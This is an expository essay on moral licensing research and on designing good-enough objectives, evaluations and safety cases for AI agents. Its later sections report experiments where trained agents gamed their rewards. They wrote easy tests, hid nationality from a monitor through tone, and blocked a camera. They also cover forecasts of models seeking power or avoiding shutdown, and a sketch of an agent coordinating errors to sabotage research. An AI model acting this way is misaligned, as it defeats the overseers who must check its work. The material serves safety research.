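### Whether anyone is watching

A newer meta-analysis, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), suggests why online replications fail. It covers 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compares those in which someone observed the participants with those in which nobody did. After correction, the licensing effect was 0.51 with an observer and −0.01 without one. The data were about nine times as likely if observed people license themselves as if they don't, and the evidence that unobserved people don't was about as strong.

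This is the best surviving evidence for licensing. It suggests that people are less concerned with privately balancing their good and bad deeds than with how much bad behaviour their reputation will excuse, which isn't a consideration when they are alone at a computer.

Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments in which the same people seemed to be present for both acts with experiments in which the second act seemed to belong to an unrelated study or was introduced by a different person. If reputation drives licensing, licensing should be weaker when the second audience doesn't know about the good deed. The estimates differed in that direction, at 0.04 with one audience and −0.09 with two, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and only 28 effects came from experiments with two audiences. The reputation account is promising, but testing it will require large experiments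 that vary who is watching and what they know.

### Spreading harm over the same people

In most licensing experiments, the good deed and the bad one affect different people, or nobody in particular. In *Sequential decision-making impacts moral judgment*, Bostyn and Roets (2022) studied a different kind of balancing by repeating a sacrificial dilemma with the same people at risk each time. In such a dilemma, a participant can let several people come to harm or divert the harm to one person. Researchers usually present a series of unrelated dilemmas, each with its own victims. Bostyn and Roets ran five preregistered studies with 1,890 participants in total.

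Repetition changed what people chose. Many wanted to spread the harm over everyone at risk, even though this meant more harm in total. In the fourth study, some participants decided how many of six electric shocks to divert from a group to one individual. The table shows the outcomes of these options for a group of two.

| Shocks diverted | Each member of the pair receives | The single person receives | Total |
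|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Someone who wants to minimize harm should divert all six, someone who refuses to harm anyone should divert none, and someone who wants to treat everybody equally should divert three. Yet 32% of these participants diverted exactly one, which fully serves none of these aims. Bostyn and Roets suggest that people strike their own balance between several concerns, and that theories in which one concern overrides the others can't explain such choices.

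In two later studies, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a real, painful shock or to give it to one other person instead. When they faced the same choice again, about a third of them switched, mainly to share the pain evenly. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that participants had watched the volunteers receive the first shocks before choosing again. One participant reported deliberately doing the opposite the second time.

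Taken together, these participants' choices make sense as an attempt to be fair, though they can look inconsistent when judged one at a time, because the participants harm one person to spare two and then do the reverse. The same concern for fairness explains what is wrong with Kwame giving one twin £1 and the other £10. Participants who switch are responding to what these particular people have already suffered. This is very different from licensing, in which someone who cheats after donating is responding to her own record. When an agent's conduct alternates between good and bad, a judge should therefore check whether the later act makes up for anything to the people the earlier one affected.

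### Language models given a moral history

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, looked for the same patterns in eight open language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They told each model to play a character, such as Alex, and gave it a one-line record of a good, bad or neutral thing Alex had done the week before. The model then made an unrelated choice. For instance, a utility company had credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and the model chose whether to return all, half or none of it. They measured how likely each model was to pick each option across 120 combinations of histories and decisions.

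A good history made the most moral option more likely than a neutral history did in all eight models, by between 0.3 and 9.7 percentage points. This effect, called consistency, is the opposite of licensing, and it was statistically significant in five models. Bad histories had no significant effect in any model, although two showed hints of compensation when the prompt included several bad deeds.

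The models may just be continuing a story about a decent person. A good deed by someone other than the character also made the moral choice more likely in three of the eight models, and a pleasant event with no moral content did so in three. The models are also very small by current standards, and the past conduct in the experiment wasn't their own. The experiment shows that an irrelevant record can influence a model's choice, but it doesn't test whether an AI agent would use its own good work as an excuse.

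### Keeping an honest account

Evidence that people use past good deeds as excuses can't settle which standard is correct. Even if everyone abused a lifetime standard, it could still correctly describe what people owe, just as false claims of self-defence don't show that self-defence never justifies force. The evidence matters more to someone choosing a standard for other people to follow. Hooker, for example, judges rules by their results, so a rule is worse if people would readily use it as an excuse.

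One warning sign is that an agent brings up her record mainly when she wants to do something questionable. Another is that she counts good deeds she hasn't done yet. Sjastad and Baumeister (2019), in *Moral self-judgment is stronger for future than past actions*, found that people think they deserve more credit for future good deeds than for past ones. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cheated more when they expected to give to charity later. That is a single study in a literature that replicates badly, but the remedy is easy. A written record should include only what the agent has already done, with the date and the amount.

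A record should also leave out good deeds that people only imagined doing. In Ferguson and colleagues' data, people who imagined a good deed tended towards licensing (0.17), while those who actually did one tended towards consistency (−0.16). This difference was no longer significant once they allowed for other differences between the studies, so it is weak evidence that real effort makes people less likely to make excuses.

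The agent may also change the rules later, for example by counting time spent with friends as charity in a year when she gave little money. A fixed pledge prevents this if it states in advance how much she owes, over what period and what counts. A standing order is even better because she doesn't have to decide again each month. The experiments don't test lifelong pledges, but the foot-in-the-door studies give some reason to expect that a modest first commitment will make later ones easier. However, those studies measure only whether people agree to the next request, not whether they keep giving for forty years.

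How she thinks about the pledge may matter too. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Susewind and Hoelzl suggesting that people use a good deed to excuse worse behaviour later when they see it as progress towards a goal, but keep behaving well when they see it as a sign of commitment. Keeping a running total encourages her to think of her giving as progress. Checking the total once a year instead of after every gift might help, though she shouldn't rely heavily on this, since Donnelly and colleagues say that it is not well understood when each effect occurs.

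Outside review is the obvious safeguard when people judge their own conduct, but the evidence on how people behave when observed is a reason to design it carefully. If people use past good deeds as excuses mostly in front of others, a reviewer who admires the agent's generosity may make things worse. A reviewer checking for harm should see the questionable act without the list of donations, which the floor makes irrelevant anyway. For example, a hospital investigating a surgeon's mistake can leave her charity work out of the file.

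## Writing a good-enough objective for an AI agent: step, episode or deployment

A person can leave a good-enough standard vague and interpret it as she goes along, but the designer of an AI agent usually has to write it as a formula. The agent's training or planning will follow that formula exactly, including any loopholes. The designer must also decide whether the formula covers each step the agent takes, each episode or the whole deployment.

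### Three formulas

Suppose an agent runs N episodes of T steps each. Write r(k, t) for the score at step t of episode k, and G(k) for the total score of episode k. The designer could choose any of these objectives:

- Step objective: r(k, t) ≥ b at every step of every episode.
- Episode objective: E[G(k)] ≥ B in every episode, where E stands for the expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.
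- Deployment objective: [G(1) + G(2) + … + G(N)] / N ≥ B.

These are absolute thresholds in Bradley's sense, though b or B could also be a fraction of the best available score.

Suppose there are 100 episodes of ten steps, each step is worth 0 to 10 units, b is 6 and B is 60. Each objective requires 6,000 of the 10,000 available units, leaving 4,000 of slack.

| Objective | Slack | Where the agent can use it |
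|---|---|---|
| Step | 4 units at each step | only at that step |
| Episode | 40 expected units in each episode | at any steps of that episode |
| Deployment | 4,000 units in total | at any steps of any episodes |

The deployment objective lets the agent do perfect work in 60 episodes and nothing in the other 40. The episode objective forbids that plan but permits a gamble in every episode, with a 60% chance of 100 units and a 40% chance of 0. The two records may look alike afterwards, but the gamble gives every user the same chance of good service, while the deployment objective lets the agent pick the 40 users who get none.

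The step objective prevents both, but it is hard to meet. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions that give a reward of 1 or 0 with unknown probabilities. The agent has an aspiration level R for each choice, say 0.7. For every action, it subtracts R from the average reward so far and multiplies the result by the number of times it has tried the action. It then picks the action with the highest score. An action with an average of 0.4 over seven tries scores −2.1, and one with an average of 0.6 over two tries scores −0.2, so the agent tries the second one again.

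Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that, if any action succeeds with probability above R, the agent will settle on such an action after enough trials. Before then it may fall short many times, and even a good-enough action sometimes scores 0. A step objective therefore makes sense only for expected scores, and an agent that is still learning can't meet it unless somebody tells it which actions are safe. A step objective also rules out useful preparation. If a coding agent scores only for working code, the steps it spends reading files score 0.

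### Carrying a target through an episode

An episode objective avoids these problems, but it has to guide the agent before the last step, because by then the target may already be out of reach. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024, slightly corrected in February 2025) gives an algorithm for this. The target, called an aspiration, is a set of acceptable values for the expected total. It can cover several quantities at once, as in buying ten apples or oranges in any mix for at most €1 each. For a single score, it is an interval.

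The algorithm first works backwards from the end of the episode to find the lowest and highest expected totals the agent can reach from every state. At each step, the agent then does the following:

1. It picks a candidate action and looks up which totals would still be reachable after it.
2. It shifts the aspiration into that range if necessary, and shrinks it if it doesn't fit. If the shift would make the expected total too high or too low, the agent randomizes between this action and one that errs in the other direction.
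3. It acts, subtracts what the step has contributed and carries the rest of the aspiration forward to the next state.

In a simplified example without chance or randomizing, an episode has two steps, each worth 0 to 10, and the total should be between 11 and 13.

| First step | Still needed | Aspiration for the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 to 13 | none, because the second step is worth at most 10 |
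| 1 | 10 to 12 | exactly 10 |
| 2 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 10 |
| 6 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 |
| 9 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |

The agent can choose anything from 1 to 10 on the first step, but a low choice raises the minimum it needs on the second, because the target is fixed at the start. The 60% bar at the three forks, by contrast, fell each time the agent did the minimum.

The upper limit of 13 also keeps the agent from maximizing. If the target were "at least 11", a first step of 9 would leave a target of anything from 2 to 10, and the agent could then maximize. Dima and colleagues want to avoid this because an agent that maximizes an imperfect score often takes extreme or nonsensical actions. They note that their agent may start with an "at least" target, like an ordinary satisficer, but as its aspirations shrink, their upper limit can fall below the maximum.

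When chance affects the outcome, the agent adjusts its target to the state it reaches. Suppose an action scores nothing itself and leads with equal probability to a rich state, where the agent can still earn 0 to 10, or a poor one, where it can earn 0 to 4. The expected total can then be anywhere from 0 to 7. If the aspiration is 3.5, halfway along that range, the agent aims for the halfway point in whichever state it reaches. Its target is 5 in the rich state and 2 in the poor one, which still averages 3.5. An agent that has bad luck therefore doesn't have to catch up, unlike the woman who put off her lifetime giving.

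The guarantee covers only the expected total, so a single run can miss the target. After a first step of 2, the agent might pick a second step that yields 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The expected total is 11, but one run in ten ends with 2. A run can also miss because the agent itself randomizes. It could toss a coin and score either 0 and then 10, or 10 and then 4. The expected total is 12, but neither possible total, 10 or 14, is in the interval.

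Dima and colleagues suggest ways to make single runs more reliable. The agent can prefer actions that keep the variance of the total low, either by staying close to the current aspiration at each step or by calculating the variance of the whole continuation. A designer can also score an event separately, as 1 if it happens and 0 if not, and include its probability in the aspiration. For example, the target could be an expected total of 11 to 13 with at most a 5% chance of ending below 8, provided that some policy can achieve both and the state records the running total.

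A wide target leaves many acceptable actions, so the designer can have the agent prefer the safer ones. The agent might favour actions that resemble what people normally do, or avoid states from which a malfunction could cause disorder in the environment. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these criteria, since that could bring back the original problem. They prefer a random choice weighted towards safer actions.

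The algorithm needs a model of the environment with known probabilities, finitely many states and no way to return to an earlier state. Few real tasks come with such a model. Preliminary experiments by the same researchers suggest that an agent can instead learn the necessary estimates from experience when there is only a single score.

### Saving up slack

Research on *bandit problems* shows what an agent gains when it can move slack from one occasion to another. In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. It has to experiment to find the best one, and the options it tries may have low payoffs.

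Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If the current site earns μ₀ per round on average and α is the fraction the company can lose, then after every round t, total expected earnings must be at least (1 − α) × μ₀ × t. The agent's budget is the amount by which its earnings exceed this minimum.

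With μ₀ = 1 and α = 0.1, each round with the current site adds 0.1 to the budget, so the agent has 10 units after 100 such rounds. A version that earns nothing uses 0.9 units per round, so the agent can try it 11 times. It will then have earned 100 units in 111 rounds, just above the minimum of 99.9, and a twelfth try would break the rule.

Stricter research applies the limit to every round. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020), each action must have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same constraint. Under this rule, Zonlex can never knowingly try a version that would earn less than 0.9, however well the site has done before. The agent can still learn from small changes to the baseline, because rewards in these problems vary smoothly with the features of an action,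 but it may never learn how well a version very different from the current site would do.

The cumulative rule applies after every round, so an agent can use past surpluses to offset a shortfall but can't count on future ones. Wu and colleagues prove that, when each option's average payoff stays the same, checking only the final total would not improve the best possible worst-case guarantee for a learning agent. A designer who wants a deployment-wide total can therefore require the running total to be on target throughout, which prevents the agent from putting off meeting the target, as a final check would allow.

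Wu and colleagues show that an agent multiplies its *regret*, the shortfall from always choosing the best option, if it plays safe at the start until its budget is large enough for all its later experiments. Their algorithm instead experiments whenever even a pessimistic estimate of the budget stays above zero and otherwise returns to the current site, which adds only a fixed amount to the regret.

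Both kinds of rule must also specify whether they limit actual or expected results. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the agent actually receives during a run. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) compares a limit on cost that must hold with high probability in each round with one that need only hold in expectation. If the limit is 1, the expectation version allows a policy that picks an action with cost 10 one time in ten and one with cost 0 otherwise, so a per-round rule stated in expectation can still permit a very bad round.

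Engineers often write such limits as a *constrained Markov decision process*. In a Markov decision process, each action earns a reward and leads to new states with fixed probabilities. The constrained version maximizes the expected total reward while keeping the expected total of some cost below a limit. A designer can turn this into a good-enough objective by requiring an expected total reward of at least B and minimizing the expected total cost. Like Dima and colleagues' aspiration, this requirement applies to the expected total of an episode, not to each run.

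### Sampling a plan or sampling its steps

The choice of unit has a much larger effect on *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to maximizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI describes this as a formal version of satisficing.

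The safety guarantee follows from a simple bound. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets it out, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to choose any particular action as the trusted distribution is. Write D(a) for the trusted probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's and C(a) for the harm the action does, which is never negative. Then

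Σ Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × C(a).

If q is 0.1, expected harm is at most ten times what it would be under the trusted distribution, whether or not the designer knows what the harm is.

In a task with several steps, the "action" in this bound can be a whole plan or a single step. Suppose a task has three steps, each with a risky shortcut that gets the highest score and has a 10% probability under the trusted distribution, independently of the other steps. Harm occurs only if the agent takes all three shortcuts, which has a probability of 0.001 under that distribution. An agent that samples one whole plan from the top 10% takes all three with a probability of 0.01, ten times the original risk. An agent that samples each step from the top 10% takes every shortcut, so harm is certain. This is 1,000 times the original risk, because each of the three steps multiplies it by 10.

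That is the worst case. If each shortcut caused a separate harm, sampling the steps separately would raise the expected total harm only tenfold. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* covers a related case where the unknown harm is a penalty in the reward and the agent quantilizes over a policy for the whole decision process. The paper describes its result as a generalization of quantilizing in repeated games when harms are independent. Designers can rarely be sure of that independence, because a harmful plan may consist of steps that are harmless alone, like the doctor's two medicines.

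Sampling each step more cautiously would also restore the bound. The q at each step would have to be about 0.46 (the cube root of 0.1) for three steps and about 0.98 for 100 steps, at which point the agent would do little more than imitate the trusted distribution. The same problem arises between episodes. A quantilizer that trades shares each day may keep each day's expected harm within ten times the human level, but that bound doesn't cover harm that depends on trades from many days together. Quantilizing over the whole deployment would fix this in theory, but it needs a trusted distribution of whole deployments, and there may be few human examples to build one from.

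Carey treats the agent's whole policy as the action in multi-step tasks. In tests on three simple games, he ranked recorded episodes by a flawed score, kept the best fraction, q, and trained networks called quantilizers to imitate them. In a pinball game, an agent could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the intended measure than agents that maximized the flawed score. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two games, including pinball, the only one in which the theoretical guarantee applied. In the third, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation.

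The guarantee also fails if the flawed score leaves out large benefits as well as harms. These benefits and harms could cancel out under the trusted distribution, but the top fraction might contain only the harms.

### Reasons to influence later episodes

A deployment objective gives the agent a reason to influence future episodes. A customer service agent with a target for its average rating could raise the average by solving problems. It could also drive away customers who tend to give low ratings, or encourage easy repeat questions. Neither tactic would help under an episode objective, which covers only the current customer. A good-enough threshold weakens the incentive to manipulate customers, since an agent that expects to reach its target anyway gains nothing by it, but the incentive returns when the agent falls behind.

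Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied a simpler form of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their standard example is a news recommender that can predict clicks better by learning what its users like or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" from a learner if it would not discover the rewarded behaviour however long it trained. For example, a recommender that gets no feedback on how its choices affect its future audience cannot learn to change that audience.

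In one test, Krueger and colleagues have an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round and always defecting averages −0.5, so a deployment objective would favour cooperation. But the agents were trained to maximise reward in the current round only, where defecting always scores higher, so they should defect.

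With ordinary training, the learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many learners in large populations then cooperated, although the reward for each round was unchanged, because the outer loop had selected learners that did well over longer periods. Q-learning, another common method, failed even without an outer loop, with the agent continuing to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. This apparently happened because the agent's current action was correlated with its previous one, and so with a good state.

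Moving the learners between copies of the environment mostly fixed this. After that, a learner that cooperated passed the benefit to a rival, which removed its advantage in selection. But the remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where selection made the system more accurate and also changed users' interests more. The systems were tiny, so these results are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in large ones. But they show that a short-term objective is not enough if another part of training rewards long-term results.

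### Training on one step at a time

The same incentive exists between the steps of an episode, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a way to remove it. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

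reward now + the overseer's approval of the action as preparation for the future.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer predicts how useful each action will be, without waiting to see its results. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer understands the purpose of each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. MONA leaves it an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval.

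They compared the methods in three settings where an early step could corrupt the scoring of a later one.

| Setting | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that must pass them | easy tests, and code that failed better ones | lower measured reward, but better code |
| Summarize a loan application, then decide on it | decisions secretly based on nationality | decisions not based on nationality |
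| Push one of two boxes into a hole watched by a camera | blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | pushed in one box |

The loan setting is the most worrying. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to avoid the penalty by describing the same facts more negatively for some nationalities, and then used that tone to make its decision. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

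Both methods used the same rewards for each step, so the difference came from how far back training carried the later rewards. In the box setting, carrying them back further made the camera trick more likely. MONA also stopped working when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished each episode and the result served as the approval score. The agent soon learned to slip nationality into the summary for the copy to use.

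These results concern steps, and the two settings with language models had only two steps per episode. The reasoning extends to episodes, since an agent whose training never credits one episode with the results of the next has no training incentive to prepare for the next one. A direct test with a larger unit was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected agents that learned from the whole series to take turns winning at a very low price, and agents that learned from one auction at a time to compete. The first kind sometimes tried to cooperate, but both kinds ended up competing.

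MONA removes the incentive for long-term tricks but does not prevent them. An agent may have picked up long-term aims elsewhere in training, or may stumble on such a trick. It can also cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer, so the steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

### What short horizons lose

An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can miss actions that help only later. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) studies agents that choose experiments by what they would learn within a fixed number of steps. It proves that for any such number and any multiple, however large, there is a task on which the agent's cost is at least that multiple of the lowest possible cost.

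The proof uses a task in which the agent can answer a question with weak direct tests or build a better instrument first. Suppose direct testing takes 1,000 actions, and an instrument that answers the question in one action takes four actions to build. The best plan then takes five actions. An agent that looks three steps ahead can't distinguish the first building step from a wasted action, because the instrument would start to help only after those three steps. It therefore tests directly and takes 1,000 actions, 200 times as many as necessary. A step objective would cause the same mistake if it required every step to make measurable progress.

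An overseer who understands the instrument can solve this by approving the building steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does as well as possible over the whole task if the approval is perfect. They also prove that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well that expert would do from each state. The agent loses performance when the overseer doesn't recognize a good plan. Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

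For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for much more capable future systems, whose plans people may be unable to check. They did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025, when developers could still expect to notice and correct most cheating. The argument for MONA gets stronger as agents improve, but its drawback also grows, because a more capable agent will have more good ideas that its overseer can't follow.

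A medium planning horizon can produce a worse result than either a shorter or a longer one. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91. Rewards of 1, 0 and 90 on one path and 0, 10 and −101 on the other would have this effect. The first agent takes the good path because 1 is more than 0, and the second takes the bad path because its first two rewards total 10 rather than 1. Full-length planning would also find the good path. A designer who lengthens the horizon should therefore test each length rather than assume that looking slightly further ahead is always better.

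### Setting targets from outside the episode

A designer can keep much of the flexibility of a deployment objective, without giving the agent a stake in later episodes, by setting a separate target for each episode in advance. If 50 experimental episodes have a target of 20 and 50 ordinary ones have a target of 100, the average target is 60, but the agent only has to consider the current episode. Dima and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy within a complex task, in which a higher level chooses subtasks and passes an aspiration for each one to a lower level.

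Whoever sets the targets should also decide which users get the experimental episodes, and the floor should still apply to those users. A budget like Zonlex's is suitable for lost revenue, but a record of good service shouldn't allow an agent to injure someone. Every step should therefore have limits on harm, and the whole plan should also be checked for harms that only a combination of steps can cause.

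If the agent's training can link episodes, its targets should not depend on its earlier scores. If a poor score led to an easier target, the agent could learn to do badly on purpose. The designer should also be careful about keeping whichever version of the agent has the best average over a month. Doing so adds an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and may select a version that has learned to change its users. Rotating the versions among separate groups of users would make it harder for any version to benefit from its own influence, though the news recommender shows that this may not be enough.

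## Judging an AI system over its whole deployment

After a designer has written an agent's objective, an evaluator still has to judge whether the finished system is good enough to use. The evaluator can look at the system's average result, its worst result, or its chance of completing a run of tasks without a failure. These measures can rank the same two systems differently.

Suppose two customer service agents, Steady and Patchy, each handle ten equally common kinds of task. Steady succeeds nine times in ten on every kind. Patchy always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, refunds to closed accounts.

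| Measure | Steady | Patchy |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Success on the worst kind of task | 90% | 0% |
| Eight successes in a row on the same kind of task, averaged over kinds | 43% | 90% |
| Eight successes in a row on tasks drawn at random | 43% | 43% |

The 43% is 0.9⁸, which assumes that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Patchy is more predictable, so the company could have human staff handle refunds. If it doesn't, customers with closed accounts will never get their money, however often they try. Steady could fail any customer, but a second attempt usually works.

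None of these figures reflects how bad a failure is. An agent that fails by giving up and apologizing can have the same success rate as one that fails by deleting the customer's order, so an evaluator also has to look at the failures.

### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k separate attempts at the same task. In the benchmark, the agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model, follows a company's rules and uses software tools to look up and change records. The scoring compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with what it should contain.

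If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The evaluator then averages this over all tasks. With nine successes in ten trials, only 9 of the 45 ways to choose eight trials leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. That is well below 43% because ten trials say little about a single task. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will often succeed in all ten and score 100%, and its estimates average out at 43%.

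Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 was below 25% on the retail tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, but researchers still use the measure. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, applies it to the 115 retail tasks and to τ-trait, a set of 218 tasks with more varied simulated customers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also uses τ-bench, partly because errors can build up over its long conversations.

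A deployment involves far more than eight attempts. To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure, an agent can fail at most about once in 9,500 tasks. Running all 218 τ-trait tasks eight times each gives 1,744 trials, too few to distinguish that agent from one that fails twice as often.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use will happen ten times, on average, in ten million uses. The chance of no failures in those ten million uses is about 1 in 22,000. As with the courts' million convictions, the expected number of failures is more informative at this scale than the chance of having none, and an evaluator should weight each failure by its severity.

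Ordinary testing can easily miss rare failures. A system that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests, but would fail about 30,000 times in ten million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that once produced a safe answer may later produce a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers or, for a specific answer, by reading the probability directly from the model.

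Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues find that if p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

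In the made-up example below, the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ in testing, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
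| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and checked them against larger ones. They compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test queries. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

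| Forecast | Extending the line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been far off. The share within a factor of ten was 86% for forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk among 90,000. Extending the line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

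Jones and colleagues found that the chance of getting at least one harmful answer across many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed. Someone who keeps trying can then get one without finding a query that works reliably.

They also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, depending on the instructions a developer had given it. Some forecasts started from tests in which the model had never been more than 50% likely to choose the bad option. Estimates of the highest probability that it would choose that option were off by 0.14 on average in these cases, only slightly better than the bell curve's 0.18. These tests used artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

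The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, but real deployments can involve billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but did not test whether it does. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when they learn what works, so a forecast from last month's queries could be much too low.

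### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Whether a few failures are acceptable depends on how much damage each can do. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage, from high-stakes ones, where they could be catastrophic. In a low-stakes setting, an evaluator can focus on average performance, because developers have time to notice bad behaviour and retrain the system.

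Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give the formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the system can come within an amount proportional to

ρ × k × √T

of what a system with the right aims would achieve. Suppose a decision can cost at most 1 unit and k is 100. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, the shortfall over a million decisions is at most 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is 0.01 per decision. The average loss shrinks because the system keeps learning. But if one decision could cost a billion units, the bound would be too large to be any use.

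Buhl and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, rely on this distinction in their sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

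The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who wins. They continue this training while the agent is in use. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training will keep the error rate below a limit, ε, during deployment.
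4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

To support the last claim, Buhl and colleagues estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session and ε is 0.1%, so it averages one error per session. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a session is about one in nine million. If one bad action is enough, the chance is 63%.

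However, errors may not be independent, and Buhl and colleagues consider an agent that coordinates them. An agent that made ten errors in one of every ten sessions, and none in the rest, would also have an average error rate of 0.1%. In general, if sabotage takes Z bad actions and a session has n actions, an average error rate of ε guarantees only that at most a fraction nε/Z of sessions contain enough errors for sabotage. In this example, that is one session in ten.

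Frequent retraining should interrupt a cluster of errors if the debate detects them, but the most dangerous errors are the ones the debate misses. Buhl and colleagues add a stricter check for the finished paper, in which the developers debate it several times and use it only if it passes every time. A paper could still mislead its readers even if each of its statements is true.

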